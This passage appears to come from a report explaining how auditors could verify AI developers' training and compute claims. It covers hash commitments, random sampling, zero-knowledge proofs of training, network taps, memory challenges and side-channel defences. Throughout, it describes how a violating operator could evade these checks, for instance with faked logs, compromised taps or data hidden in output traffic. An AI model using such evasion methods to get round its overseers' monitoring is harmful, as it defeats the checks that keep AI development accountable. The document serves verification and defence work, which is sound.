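Honest answers were typically 0.088 apart, so a tolerance of 0.608 was far too loose for most questions. Alimoğlu then set each question's tolerance to the average distance between the reruns plus one standard deviation. All three rules in the table use the same five reruns.

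| Tolerance | Honest answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | B for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 15 of 15 | 2 of 29 | 1.07 |
| Best fixed value, chosen after seeing the results | 15 of 15 | 9 of 29 | 1.45 |
| Separate for each question | 15 of 15 | 19 of 29 | 2.9 |

The separate tolerance also caught 11 of 15 answers from an attacker that knew the rule and targeted it, while the fixed tolerance caught none. When the attacker could decline to answer if it seemed unlikely to succeed, the separate tolerance caught 6 of 10.

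These are small samples from one artificial workflow, and Alimoğlu worked alone. The new rule accepted all 15 honest answers, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It also needs enough reruns to estimate the spread. With only three reruns, it rejected three of the 15 honest answers. Even at its best, it accepted about a third of the wrong answers.

Training checks may have a similar problem. Su and colleagues found that honest gradient differences are usually largest early in training, and they set OVIG's boundary from those early steps. This keeps false alarms low but probably makes the boundary looser than later steps require. An auditor could instead rerun the same segment on several types of chip and set the tolerance from the spread of the results. Alimoğlu's experiments suggest this is worth trying, but they cannot show how well it would work for training.

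### Runs, experiments and data outside the record

If every segment reproduces and the auditor has good reason to think the record is unique, she knows how the developer got from the declared starting weights to the finished model. She still has no evidence about whether the developer did a second, undeclared run. Baker and colleagues treat the search for such runs as a separate task.

The record also omits failed attempts, trial runs and abandoned versions unless the auditor asks for them. SciCheck, for example, lets researchers explore freely and checks only the runs they choose to submit. This may be reasonable for a scientific result, but a claim about total compute could then omit a large amount of computation. A genuine result may also have taken less computation than the developer declared. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could hide other work by overstating the compute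 used for declared work.

If the starting weights are random, the auditor can check how the developer generated them. Many runs instead start from an existing model, whose history becomes part of the new model's. Chang and colleagues say the usual approach is to ask whether the earlier model has its own training record. If that model also started from another one, the auditor has to go back further, possibly to a company that has no obligation to show her anything.

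The origin of the data raises the same difficulty. Rerunning confirms that a document went into training, but not who wrote it or whether the developer had permission to use it. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers trace a random sample of the data to a public dataset, to an outside supplier or, for artificial data, to the program that generated it. They caution that somebody could have tampered with those sources too. If the program was a language model, the computation used to train it and to generate the data will be missing from the record unless the developer declares it separately.

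## Questions chosen after the records are fixed

An auditor who reruns ten segments of a training run learns about the other segments only if the developer did not know which ten she would pick. A developer that knew could make those ten genuine and leave the rest false. She can rule this out by making the developer fix its whole record before anybody knows the questions. The developer then needs a good answer to every question she might ask.

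The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator commits to every segment of its record.
2. The auditor makes a random draw that the operator can neither predict nor influence.
3. The operator opens the chosen segments, which means handing them over with evidence that they are the ones it committed to.
4. The auditor checks them, for example by re-execution.

### Commitments and hash trees

A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record, so that anyone can detect later changes to it. A hash function produces the fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same string, so an operator that has published the string cannot swap the file unnoticed.

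If the operator hashed the whole record at once, the auditor would need all of it to check one segment. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Suppose there are eight segments. The operator hashes each one, hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, then those in pairs to get two, and then the last pair to get the root, which it publishes. To open segment 3, the operator hands over the segment and three hashes: one for segment 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. The auditor hashes segment 3 herself, uses the three hashes to recompute the root, and checks that it matches the published one. Doubling the length of the record adds only one hash to each opening, so opening one item in a record of a billion takes about 30 hashes.

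Su and colleagues commit to training data, checkpoints and optimizer states. They include each item's position in its hash, which stops the operator from reordering the items later. Optimizer states are the running averages that many training algorithms keep alongside the weights, and an auditor could not repeat a training step exactly without them.

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since the commitment was made, but a developer can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one. A developer that commits after every training step has much less time to construct a false history than one that commits a month after the run.

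### Keeping the draw unpredictable

If the operator learns the auditor's questions before it commits to its records, all the checks are worthless. So if the auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that a violator has seen her choices in advance, B can be no more than 50, however many checks she makes.

Influence over the draw can do as much damage. Suppose a false record has a 4.9% chance of passing on each draw. If the operator could ask for a new draw whenever it disliked the last one, it would have an even chance of passing within 14 draws. The auditor therefore has to allow only one draw per record and count an abandoned audit as a failure.

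*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) sets out an order of events that meets both requirements. Before training starts, the auditor chooses a secret random seed and publishes a commitment to it. The developer publishes fingerprints throughout the run, each incorporating the one before. At the end, the auditor signs the last fingerprint and only then reveals the seed, and both sides use it to calculate the same list of questions. The auditor's commitment protects the developer by preventing her from changing the seed after she sees the records. If the developer fails to open a chosen item, she rejects the claim and does not draw a replacement.

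The developer also has to keep whatever the auditor might ask for. The weights of the language model Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from every step of a 100,000-step run would take about 81 petabytes. The developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints and recreate the steps between them exactly. Another option is to divide the run into windows, each with its own secret seed, and finish the questions about each window before the developer deletes that window's files.

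### Why an auditor with little memory needs a secret

In *Split Tallies*, Alpay and Sarıoğlu (2026) prove that some auditors need secret randomness. Their setting is much simpler than AI training. One party, the maintainer, keeps a changing set of numbers and answers questions about it, such as whether 7 is in the set. The auditor sees every request and answer, along with supporting notes from the maintainer, but can store very little. At the end she must decide whether all the answers were correct.

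Suppose the auditor uses no randomness and the set contains two of the numbers from 1 to 4. There are six such sets. Her two bits of memory have only four possible states, so at least two of the sets must leave her in the same state. Say these are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. If the set is {1, 2} and the maintainer falsely answers that 2 is absent, it can supply the notes that would have been honest for {1, 3}. The auditor's memory and everything she sees from then on are the same in both cases, so she must either accept the false answer or reject an honest maintainer whose set is {1, 3}.

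For n numbers out of a possible 2n, an auditor who never rejects an honest maintainer and never accepts a false answer needs at least 2n − log₂(2n + 1) bits of memory, or about 250 kilobytes for a million numbers. Making random choices doesn't help if the maintainer sees them beforehand. The maintainer can then fool any auditor who has less memory than this and always accepts honest maintainers, because some false answer will pass whatever her random choices are.

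An auditor who keeps one number secret can avoid this limit. Alpay and Sarıoğlu's auditor stores five words of memory, including the secret, and a one-bit flag. The auditor keeps two running products, one for entries the maintainer creates and one for entries it uses up, and each factor depends on the secret. The products always match if the maintainer was honest. If any of its T answers was false, they match with probability at most (4T + 1)/p, where p is a large prime number. For a million operations and p = 2^61 − 1, that probability is less than two in a trillion, however much computing power the maintainer has.

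An AI auditor, by contrast, rarely sees each operation as it happens. The memory limit also assumes a maintainer with unlimited computing power. If the operator cannot break the hash function, a 256-bit hash is enough to commit it to a record of any length. The AI auditor needs secrecy mainly because she has time to check only part of the record.

### Three hundred checks

Suppose 1% of a very large committed record is false, and the auditor checks 300 items chosen at random. She misses every false item with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049. If honest operators always pass, B is about 20.

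Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a violator's record is wholly disconnected from the real run. It describes a consistent computation, so every item passes, but that computation is not the one the claim is about. Then

B = 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.049) ≈ 10

From even prior odds, the auditor ends at about 91% instead of 95%. The table shows what more checks would do.

| Random checks | Chance of missing a 1% falsification | B, no disconnected records | B, 5% chance of a disconnected record |
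|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 20 | 10 |
| 600 | 0.24% | 416 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | about 23,000 | 20 |

Going from 300 to 600 checks is worthwhile even in the last column. Beyond 600, the auditor would do better to look for evidence that connects the record to the chips.

### Proofs about a calculation

Checking an item need not mean repeating it. Suppose an operator multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), X and Y, and claims that the result is Z. If each has 1,000 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion smaller ones. Freivalds' algorithm needs only about three million. After the operator has committed to Z, the auditor picks a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and checks whether

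X(Yr) = Zr

If Z is correct, the two sides always agree. If Z is wrong and the arithmetic is done exactly, with whole numbers modulo a prime p, they agree with probability at most 1/p. With p = 101 that is about 1%, and a second random list reduces it to about one in 10,000. If the operator had known r in advance, it could have chosen a wrong Z that satisfied the equation.

This is a simple interactive proof, in which the auditor asks random questions and the operator must answer consistently. Its completeness is the probability that a true claim passes, here 100%. Its soundness error is the highest probability that a false claim passes under the protocol's assumptions. Repeating the test n times with fresh random numbers raises the soundness error to the power n. Repeated audit checks often reduce error by less than this because they share a cause of failure, but here the auditor's own random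 numbers make the rounds independent. The resulting B applies only to the claim that Z is the product of X and Y.

Longer calculations need more elaborate checks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol as a common building block. The protocol checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, each with a new random question, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

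A zero-knowledge proof also protects the operator, because the auditor learns nothing except that the claim is true. Cryptographers prove this by building a simulator, a program that imitates proof transcripts without access to the secrets. If nobody can feasibly tell the imitations from real transcripts, the real ones cannot reveal anything useful about the secrets either. In a training audit, the developer could keep its data, weights and code private, but the auditor would still see the commitments, the length of the run and the result.

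Operators can also produce many of these proofs without a live auditor by deriving the questions from a hash of the committed material. This is safe when the soundness error is extremely small, but at 4.9% it would be far too risky, because an operator that calculates its own questions can check whether a record will pass before submitting it.

### The price of a zero-knowledge training proof

Under the definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), anyone who can produce a valid proof of training must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm produces the committed model, and the proof must reveal nothing more about the data or the model. *ZKBoost* applies this definition to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and needs far less computation than a large language model.

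For language models, producing proofs still takes too much computation to be practical. Xia and colleagues review systems that prove low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. With models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step took 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. In Xia and colleagues' own measurements, a 13-billion-parameter configuration did not fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory but ran on one with 80. Checking a finished proof takes between milliseconds and seconds.

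These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU performs. They convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition makes no difference. GPUs round intermediate results, so applying Freivalds' algorithm directly to their output would reject honest operators.

### A protocol for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed, including the rounding. Their first target is dense pre-training, the main training run of a model that uses all its parameters for every token. The developer first commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of one training step. The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer has to prove that it carried out a first step on them correctly.

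During the run, the developer commits to six intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step. An independent device also fingerprints the traffic between machines, because the developer could otherwise commit to consistent records of a computation that never happened. Once the auditor reveals her seed, the developer reruns the chosen steps and proves that the results follow from the committed values. The proof covers a random sample of the numbers in each large matrix product. If 1% of the numbers in a product are wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 misses them all is about 10^-20.

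The protocol is much less certain to find false steps. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor samples 1,000, the probability that she misses them all is about 4.3 × 10^-5. If one step in 100,000 is false, the same sample finds it about 1% of the time, and a pass has a B of only 1.01 against that violation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the protocol would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of this comes from making the GPUs' results exactly reproducible, which added 1.6–8.2% to training time when they tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. They estimate that the proofs would cost only about $326,000, but that budget covers ten complete steps and 10,600 smaller checks. If 1% of the steps were falsified, checking ten complete steps alone would miss it 90% of the time. At their estimate of $14,000 per complete step, proving 1,000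 would cost $14 million.

Checking a declared limit on compute should be much cheaper, at an estimated $15,000–$25,000. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it had committed to, half its steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of revealing this. The checks can detect undeclared data only if it went into the committed run.

Nobody has demonstrated the whole protocol at any scale, so "possible" in the paper's title is a forecast, though one with unusually specific milestones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. The riskiest problem is proving a backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters. If that is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also doesn't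 yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present a system that already works on models of up to 2 billion parameters. A recording program runs alongside the training code. It fingerprints the data, weights and optimizer state before each update, and the weights and optimizer state again afterwards. It then uses those fingerprints to generate a random number, which gives the update a 1% chance of being selected for replay. Because the number does not exist until the fingerprints do, the trainer cannot limit its cheating to updates that will go unchecked.

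A valid certificate is meant to show that the declared procedure produced the final model from a known starting state, using only the recorded data. A verifier can also ask whether a particular text was in the training data. In tests on a 100-million-parameter model, the system reliably detected undeclared additions to the data, which the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues had not detected reliably.

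The system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures come from training a 2.02-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, on two GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many parameters.

Honest runs always pass, according to Liu and Sharma's completeness theorem. A run with one false update escapes replay 99% of the time, and a run with 300 false updates escapes about 5% of the time. Their proven bound is weaker when a change to the weights does not show up in the fingerprint, because a replay then compares only one randomly chosen weight. The evidence for that case is mostly experimental. Liu and Sharma optimised altered versions of the 100-million-parameter model to match the original's fingerprint, and the system detected every one they reported.

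The guarantee depends heavily on the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program, and they protect it by making its code hard to read. They describe some of the protection for the surrounding software as "best-effort". In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace this assumption, but the overheads were measured on the version without one. The chance that a violator could defeat the program counts towards c, whatever the replay rate.

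The method also assumes that the verifier registers each attempt when it starts and counts abandoned attempts as failures. Otherwise, the trainer could keep trying until a false run passed. The verifier must also have the starting weights and be able to tell whether they contain undeclared information, which may be hard if they come from an existing model.

### Valid certificates for bad models

Other cryptographic schemes certify how well a finished model performs. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer can obtain a valid certificate for a model that performs badly in use. In one demonstration, a model had a certified accuracy of over 99% on the audit dataset but scored less than 30% on new examples from the same distribution.

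The model really was that accurate on the audit dataset, so the cryptography did not fail. Most existing security definitions cover only a fixed dataset, and a developer could engineer the training data so that the model did well in the audit and poorly elsewhere. A tiny soundness error would not have prevented this, since it limits only the chance of proving a false statement. Luck and colleagues propose stricter definitions and a general protocol, which they prove meets those definitions.

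Choosing the test questions after the developer has committed to the model should make this kind of preparation harder. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves how well a committed checkpoint performs on inputs the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the covered parts of one 512-token test took 131 seconds, and the proving time does not depend on how long the model trained. The auditor still has to choose inputs that resemble those the model will receive in use.

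### Other runs and false inputs

A proof of training, like a rerun, doesn't show whether the developer also carried out a second run that it never committed to. The proof is equally valid either way, so it has a B of 1 against such a run.

The inputs may also be false. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that a trainer commit to a dataset together with a manifest of its sources and the rules for which data may be used. A proof can then show that each batch came from that dataset and met the rules. But as with a rerun, the proof would still be valid if the manifest or the documents were false.

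Some proof systems aim for a soundness error of 2^-128, which would make B about 10^38 for the statement they prove. The 1/c ceiling still applies to the auditor's question, because a violator may have proved a true statement about the wrong computation.

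## Measurements the operator does not control

An auditor can use her own equipment to record what goes into and out of the chips, so that the operator can't choose which computation to commit to. She can also give the operator's machines tasks that use up the memory and time a violator would need to do hidden work or fake answers.

### Logs inside the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed putting the recorder in the chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip and copy the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It would also save a hash of the copy in a location that only the firmware can write to. If the operator knew the moments in advance, it could swap in different weights just before each one.

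Inspectors would choose chips at random from a directory of owners, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to supply a training transcript, which consists of the data, settings and checkpoints of a run that produced those weights. The two sides would check the transcripts by re-running parts of the training on a small cluster that both trust.

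Inspecting randomly chosen chips makes large runs fairly easy to catch. Suppose a rule limits training to 1.27 × 10^26 operations, and an operator with 100,000 H100s spends a year taking a run from that limit to twice the limit. Even at full speed, the extra training needs about 4,030 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved one in any 30-day period. Inspecting a randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.0403 × 0.95, or about 3.8%, chance of exposing the run, and 60 inspections over the year have a 90% chance of finding it. If the limit were 3.14 × 10^23, roughly the training compute of GPT-3, the operator would need only about ten chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 for the same chance of finding the run.

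Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 operations. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The scheme relies on chipmakers to sign only firmware that keeps the logs. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's security features, and expects inspectors to notice the damage afterwards. Many chips already in use lack the necessary features. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

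Later designs moved the recorder from the chip to the cables. An auditor can then monitor the use of models as well as their training, on existing chips and without having to trust the chipmaker. Some designs also replace the jointly trusted cluster with separate computers that check each other.

### From network tap to verdict

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an inspection system built around taps. The system is meant for rival states, and the draft assumes that the operator wants to hide computation and the auditor wants to steal the operator's models.

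A group of perhaps a few hundred chips sits inside a closed perimeter, and all data entering or leaving must pass through a tapped cable. When a customer sends a question to a model inside, the question and answer cross the cable mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic. The tap hashes each group of data packets without interpreting it and sends the auditor only the hashes. The operator keeps the underlying data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and lists what data each stretch of hashes covers.

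The operator also receives a copy of everything the tap sends. It recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else. The tap leaves out timestamps because their last digits could carry stolen data. Instead, both sides note when each hash arrives.

Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data, along with the model and settings, into an isolated facility on its own premises. The facility has at least three small clusters: one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reconstructs the question and answer, and reruns the computation. It then applies the agreed rules, for example by checking whether the model is on an approved list. If the clusters agree, the facility releases a very short result, which may be only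 the hashes it checked.

The audit can fail in three ways before that point. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails outright. If re-execution gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a false setting or a technical fault. If the clusters produce different results, no result leaves the facility, and the two sides again investigate. A malicious cluster could leak one bit by causing a mismatch, so the two sides need to agree in advance how many mismatches to tolerate.

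Re-execution has to reproduce the original answer exactly, which is difficult when chips round differently. To address this, Cankaya has the operator record the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided and how many requests were processed together. Only the last changes during normal service. Cankaya's emulator has reproduced the arithmetic of the language model Qwen3-4B in this way, though it is not yet efficient.

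Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated facility. Using a published proving speed for a 13-billion-parameter model, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If every proof passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. But the fleet would answer about 17 billion requests a day, so nearly five million of them could still break the rules.

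### Who has to trust each part

Cankaya avoids chips that both sides must trust, mainly because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions. Researchers have built a malicious circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

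In Cankaya's design, each side trusts no processors but its own. Both sides also have to trust the parts that direct the data, but these are simple enough to inspect.

| Part | Who has to trust it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both | They contain no computing parts, and either side can send one to a laboratory at short notice |
| Network tap | Auditor | The operator recalculates every hash |
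| Gateway that cleans outgoing signals | Operator | A splitter shows the auditor what the gateway sent |
| Evaluation clusters | Each party trusts its own | Nothing leaves unless the clusters agree |
| Fast chips used for re-execution | Nobody | A small trusted device compares their answers with the operator's |

The gateway converts light into electrical signals and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. It can also change the signals' timing so that the auditor's equipment can't use delays as a code. The small device in the last row gives the fast chips the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't pass by copying it.

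Redundancy protects some parts of the system much better than others. Suppose the auditor thinks a violator has a 2% chance of compromising her evaluation cluster and an independent 2% chance of compromising the third party's. The chance of compromising both is then only 0.04%. But a violator that gets past the perimeter doesn't need to compromise either cluster. If the auditor puts the chance of a gap in the perimeter at 3% and of a compromised tap at 1%, c is about 4% and B cannot exceed 25, however secure the clusters are.

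A compromised tap would have to keep producing plausible hashes, because the auditor would notice if they stopped. This makes an attack harder, but Cankaya points out that a violator could rehearse in secret on a copy of the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap with built-in redundancy, in which processors from parties that distrust each other check the hashes.

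### How much can leave unnoticed

A violator might hide the results of secret work in otherwise normal traffic. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each token of the output. If the computation gives the observed token a probability p, that token could carry about log₂(1/p) bits of unexplained information. A million tokens could therefore carry a million bits if p is 1/2 for each token, but only about 14,500 bits if p is 0.99.

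Data could also leave through radio signals or power lines without passing the tap. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years, while sending a 3,000-character answer would take 24 seconds. Such a limit would therefore be far better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the building than at preventing its secret use.

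### Filling the memory

A memory challenge leaves an operator less memory for hidden work. The auditor fills a machine's spare memory with random data, which nobody can compress, and later asks for parts of it back. If the operator has deleted some of the data to free memory, it may not be able to return what the auditor asks for.

Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the declared work needs 50. The auditor fills 29 of the other 30 with random data. A hidden model with seven billion 16-bit parameters needs 14 gigabytes, so the operator would have to delete 13 of the 29. If the auditor then asks for ten random blocks, the chance that the operator still has them all is

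(16/29)^10 ≈ 0.26%

If honest operators always answer correctly, a pass has a B of about 380 against this violation. The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the chip's full capacity and that the operator can't predict her questions. She must also challenge the 50 gigabytes of declared data, or the operator could overwrite some of that instead. The calculation also assumes that the operator has no other copy of the random data that it can retrieve in time. If there is a 2% chance that a violator has such a copy, B falls to about 44.

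The simplest formal model has one machine with S bits of memory and no outside storage. The auditor sends 0.99S random bits at the start and asks for all of them back at the end. A machine that keeps 100 bits too few must guess the rest, which succeeds with probability at most 2^-100. A machine that passes therefore has only about 1% of its memory free during the test. Some programs can use full memory as working space and restore its contents afterwards, but this is probably of limited use.

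Sending enough data to fill an 80-gigabyte chip takes about 13 minutes at a tenth of a gigabyte per second. The auditor could instead send a short random seed, which the machine expands through a deliberately slow calculation until its memory is full. She then keeps asking questions whose answers depend on all the stored data. A machine that still holds the data can answer before the deadline, but one that has deleted a substantial share must repeat the slow calculation and will miss it.

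This protocol may not work on real hardware. A GPU is connected to an ordinary processor, disks and often thousands of other GPUs, which might store the data or do some of the calculation. Nobody has shown that the deadlines would still distinguish compliance from cheating on an H100. The protocol also tests only whether a machine is idle. Extending it to arbitrary useful work would require running scrambled programs that reveal nothing about how they operate, and current methods for this are far too slow. If two states only want to run one approved model, it may be easier to put the chips at a neutral site and have technicians from both countries set them up.

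Very short deadlines could help detect data stored elsewhere. Cankaya gives typical times of 70–200 nanoseconds to read a server's own memory and 1,000–2,000 nanoseconds to fetch data from another server. On a carefully tuned connection, timing noise is mostly below 80 nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable. But to Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated this by timing servers over a network. Filling all the memory in a group of chips would also interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours.

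### Chips that report on themselves

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, in which the chip runs software in a protected area and uses a secret key to sign a statement identifying that software. Checking the signature, a step called attestation, can show an auditor that the chip loaded the expected model and code.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the companies that designed and made the chip and managed its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, adds that current systems give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

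*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) shows how an operator could use verified receipts for its workloads in compute accounting to support a claim that it did no prohibited runs. The operator could also combine a month's receipts into a single statement that a group of chips did no AI work.

| Method | What the auditor's trust rests on | State of development |
|---|---|---|
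| Logs inside the chip | The chipmaker, its signed firmware and inspections for damage | Proposal |
| Confidential computing | The chipmaker and its handling of secret keys | In use, with limits on model size and physical security |
| Network taps and re-execution | Her own tap and computers, and a perimeter that both sides inspect | Prototypes of some parts |
| Memory challenges | A known memory capacity and a reliable clock | Early experiments |

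Confidential computing could be enough for some claims if the auditor trusts the chipmaker. An auditor working for a US state may trust an American chipmaker, but a Chinese auditor checking an American operator probably would not. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by researchers at Oxford, suggests using confidential computing and network taps in parallel. Because the two methods have different roots of trust, a compromised key would not also defeat the tap.

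### The building and the supply chain

A tap provides no evidence about data that travels another way. Cankaya's design therefore requires continuous monitoring of the people entering the data centre, the equipment they touch, the tap's cables, and radio and sound signals from the servers. Inspectors also check sensors, seals and optical parts at random. Cankaya does not rely on tamper-evident seals alone, because a state's laboratories may be able to defeat them in ways the other side doesn't know about.

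MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes combining cheap enclosures with sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. The materials would cost an estimated 1% or less of the price of the monitored chips, but guards and inspectors would cost extra. Suitable parts may also be hard to obtain in large numbers. The best power-line filters, for example, are mostly assembled and tested by hand.

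Inspectors also need to know where the equipment came from. Shavit's directory of owners would track AI chips from the factory, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Taps and sensors can use less advanced chips, which Harack and colleagues suggest the two sides could manufacture together. Neither side can fully check a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

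The operator has as much reason to worry about the isolated evaluation facility as the auditor does about the data centre, because the facility handles model weights and customers' data on computers that the auditor partly controls. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The facility might need only three server racks, though, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

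Harack and colleagues would put the evaluation computers in a neutral data centre that both sides build and secure. Cankaya prefers a facility at each operator's site, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form, but this means more facilities to protect, any one of which could leak. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* proposes a less intrusive option, which is to restrict and measure only the amount and speed of traffic between groups of chips. The auditor would learn much less about the operator's business, but also much less about what the chips were doing.

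### Could this work within a few years?

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computation, but could do so after five years of intensive work if governments make a serious effort. They reach this conclusion even under several pessimistic assumptions, including efficient training spread across many sites and rapid improvement in algorithms. They expect new security features inside AI chips to take several years to reach enough data centres, while external devices might take only months to design, build and install.

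The estimate of months covers only the devices, and a complete inspection system would take longer. Harack and colleagues list the difficulty, cost and timing of large-scale network monitoring as unanswered questions. They also say that without political will, AI computation will remain largely unverifiable.

Cankaya's complete system is still a proposal, but some of its parts already exist. MIRI reports that Ulyssean built a prototype network tap in 2025 and Amodo built another in 2026. Researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Cankaya wants a simpler version with its functions fixed in hardware, which nobody has built. Nuclear inspection has precedents for computers that examine secret measurements and release only a yes-or-no result, but their tasks are far simpler than re-executing an AI model.

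Several of the remaining problems could change the design or its cost:

- Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does. The perimeter may have to enclose the whole training cluster, or the auditor may need taps on much faster internal links.
- The cost estimate in Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the expected customer traffic. Researchers still need to measure what actually enters and leaves an AI data centre.
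- The tap needs a secure power supply and a way to raise an alarm that the operator cannot block.
- The two sides need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch came from cheating or a fault.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about current technology. They expect violators to be able to circumvent both on-chip and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved problems they list include checking from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the declared work, and detecting code or data written to fool a partial re-execution. A perfect tap would not solve the second problem, because it could accurately record a computation designed to mislead the auditor.

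These assessments are compatible, since Harack and colleagues argue that a working system does not depend on speculative advances, and Baker and colleagues identify the engineering still needed to build one. For now, an auditor has little basis for assigning a very low c to any of these systems, because nobody has tested a complete one against a capable adversary. The first auditors under the Illinois law will probably have to work without such a system.

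## Independent sources and penalties for cheating

An auditor with no equipment of her own in the data centre can still get information from people and institutions that the operator doesn't control. A law can also make cheating not worth the risk, even if any one audit would probably miss it. These remedies address the last two premises behind the limit, which are that the checks share a cause of failure and that the auditor needs high confidence.

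### When two sources are independent

Two sources are independent for an auditor's purposes if violators who get past one are no more likely than other violators to get past the other, and the same holds for honest operators. The auditor can then multiply the two sources' Bayes factors.

Suppose 10% of operators who violate the rules have faked their whole log and pass every check of it. The other violators pass each check 20% of the time, and honest operators always pass. Suppose also that an outside source, perhaps an employee or an intelligence service, would report 40% of violations and wrongly accuse 1% of honest operators.

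| Evidence | B |
|---|---|
| One check of the log | 3.6 |
| Two checks of the same log | 7.4 |
| Ten checks of the same log | 10.0 |
| One check of the log, and no outside report | 5.9 |
| Ten checks of the log, and no outside report | 16.5 |

At first, a second check of the log gives stronger evidence that the claim is true than the absence of a report from the outside source. But the evidence from repeated log checks is capped at a factor of 1/c, which is 10 here, while the outside source also reports 40% of violators who have faked the entire log. If the source reports a violation, the odds that the claim is true fall by a factor of 40.

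The last two rows assume that violators who can fake a log are no better than others at keeping a secret. A government might be good at both. If the outside source reported only 10% of the violators who faked the log, B in the last row would be 11, barely above the log's own ceiling. Software engineers have met the same problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

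### Grading an audit by its weakest part

*Who Audits Whom* proposes that auditors of AI agents rate their own independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls and pays the auditor, how many technical components the auditor's tools share with the audited system, and who could have altered or invented the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a violator needs only one weak point.

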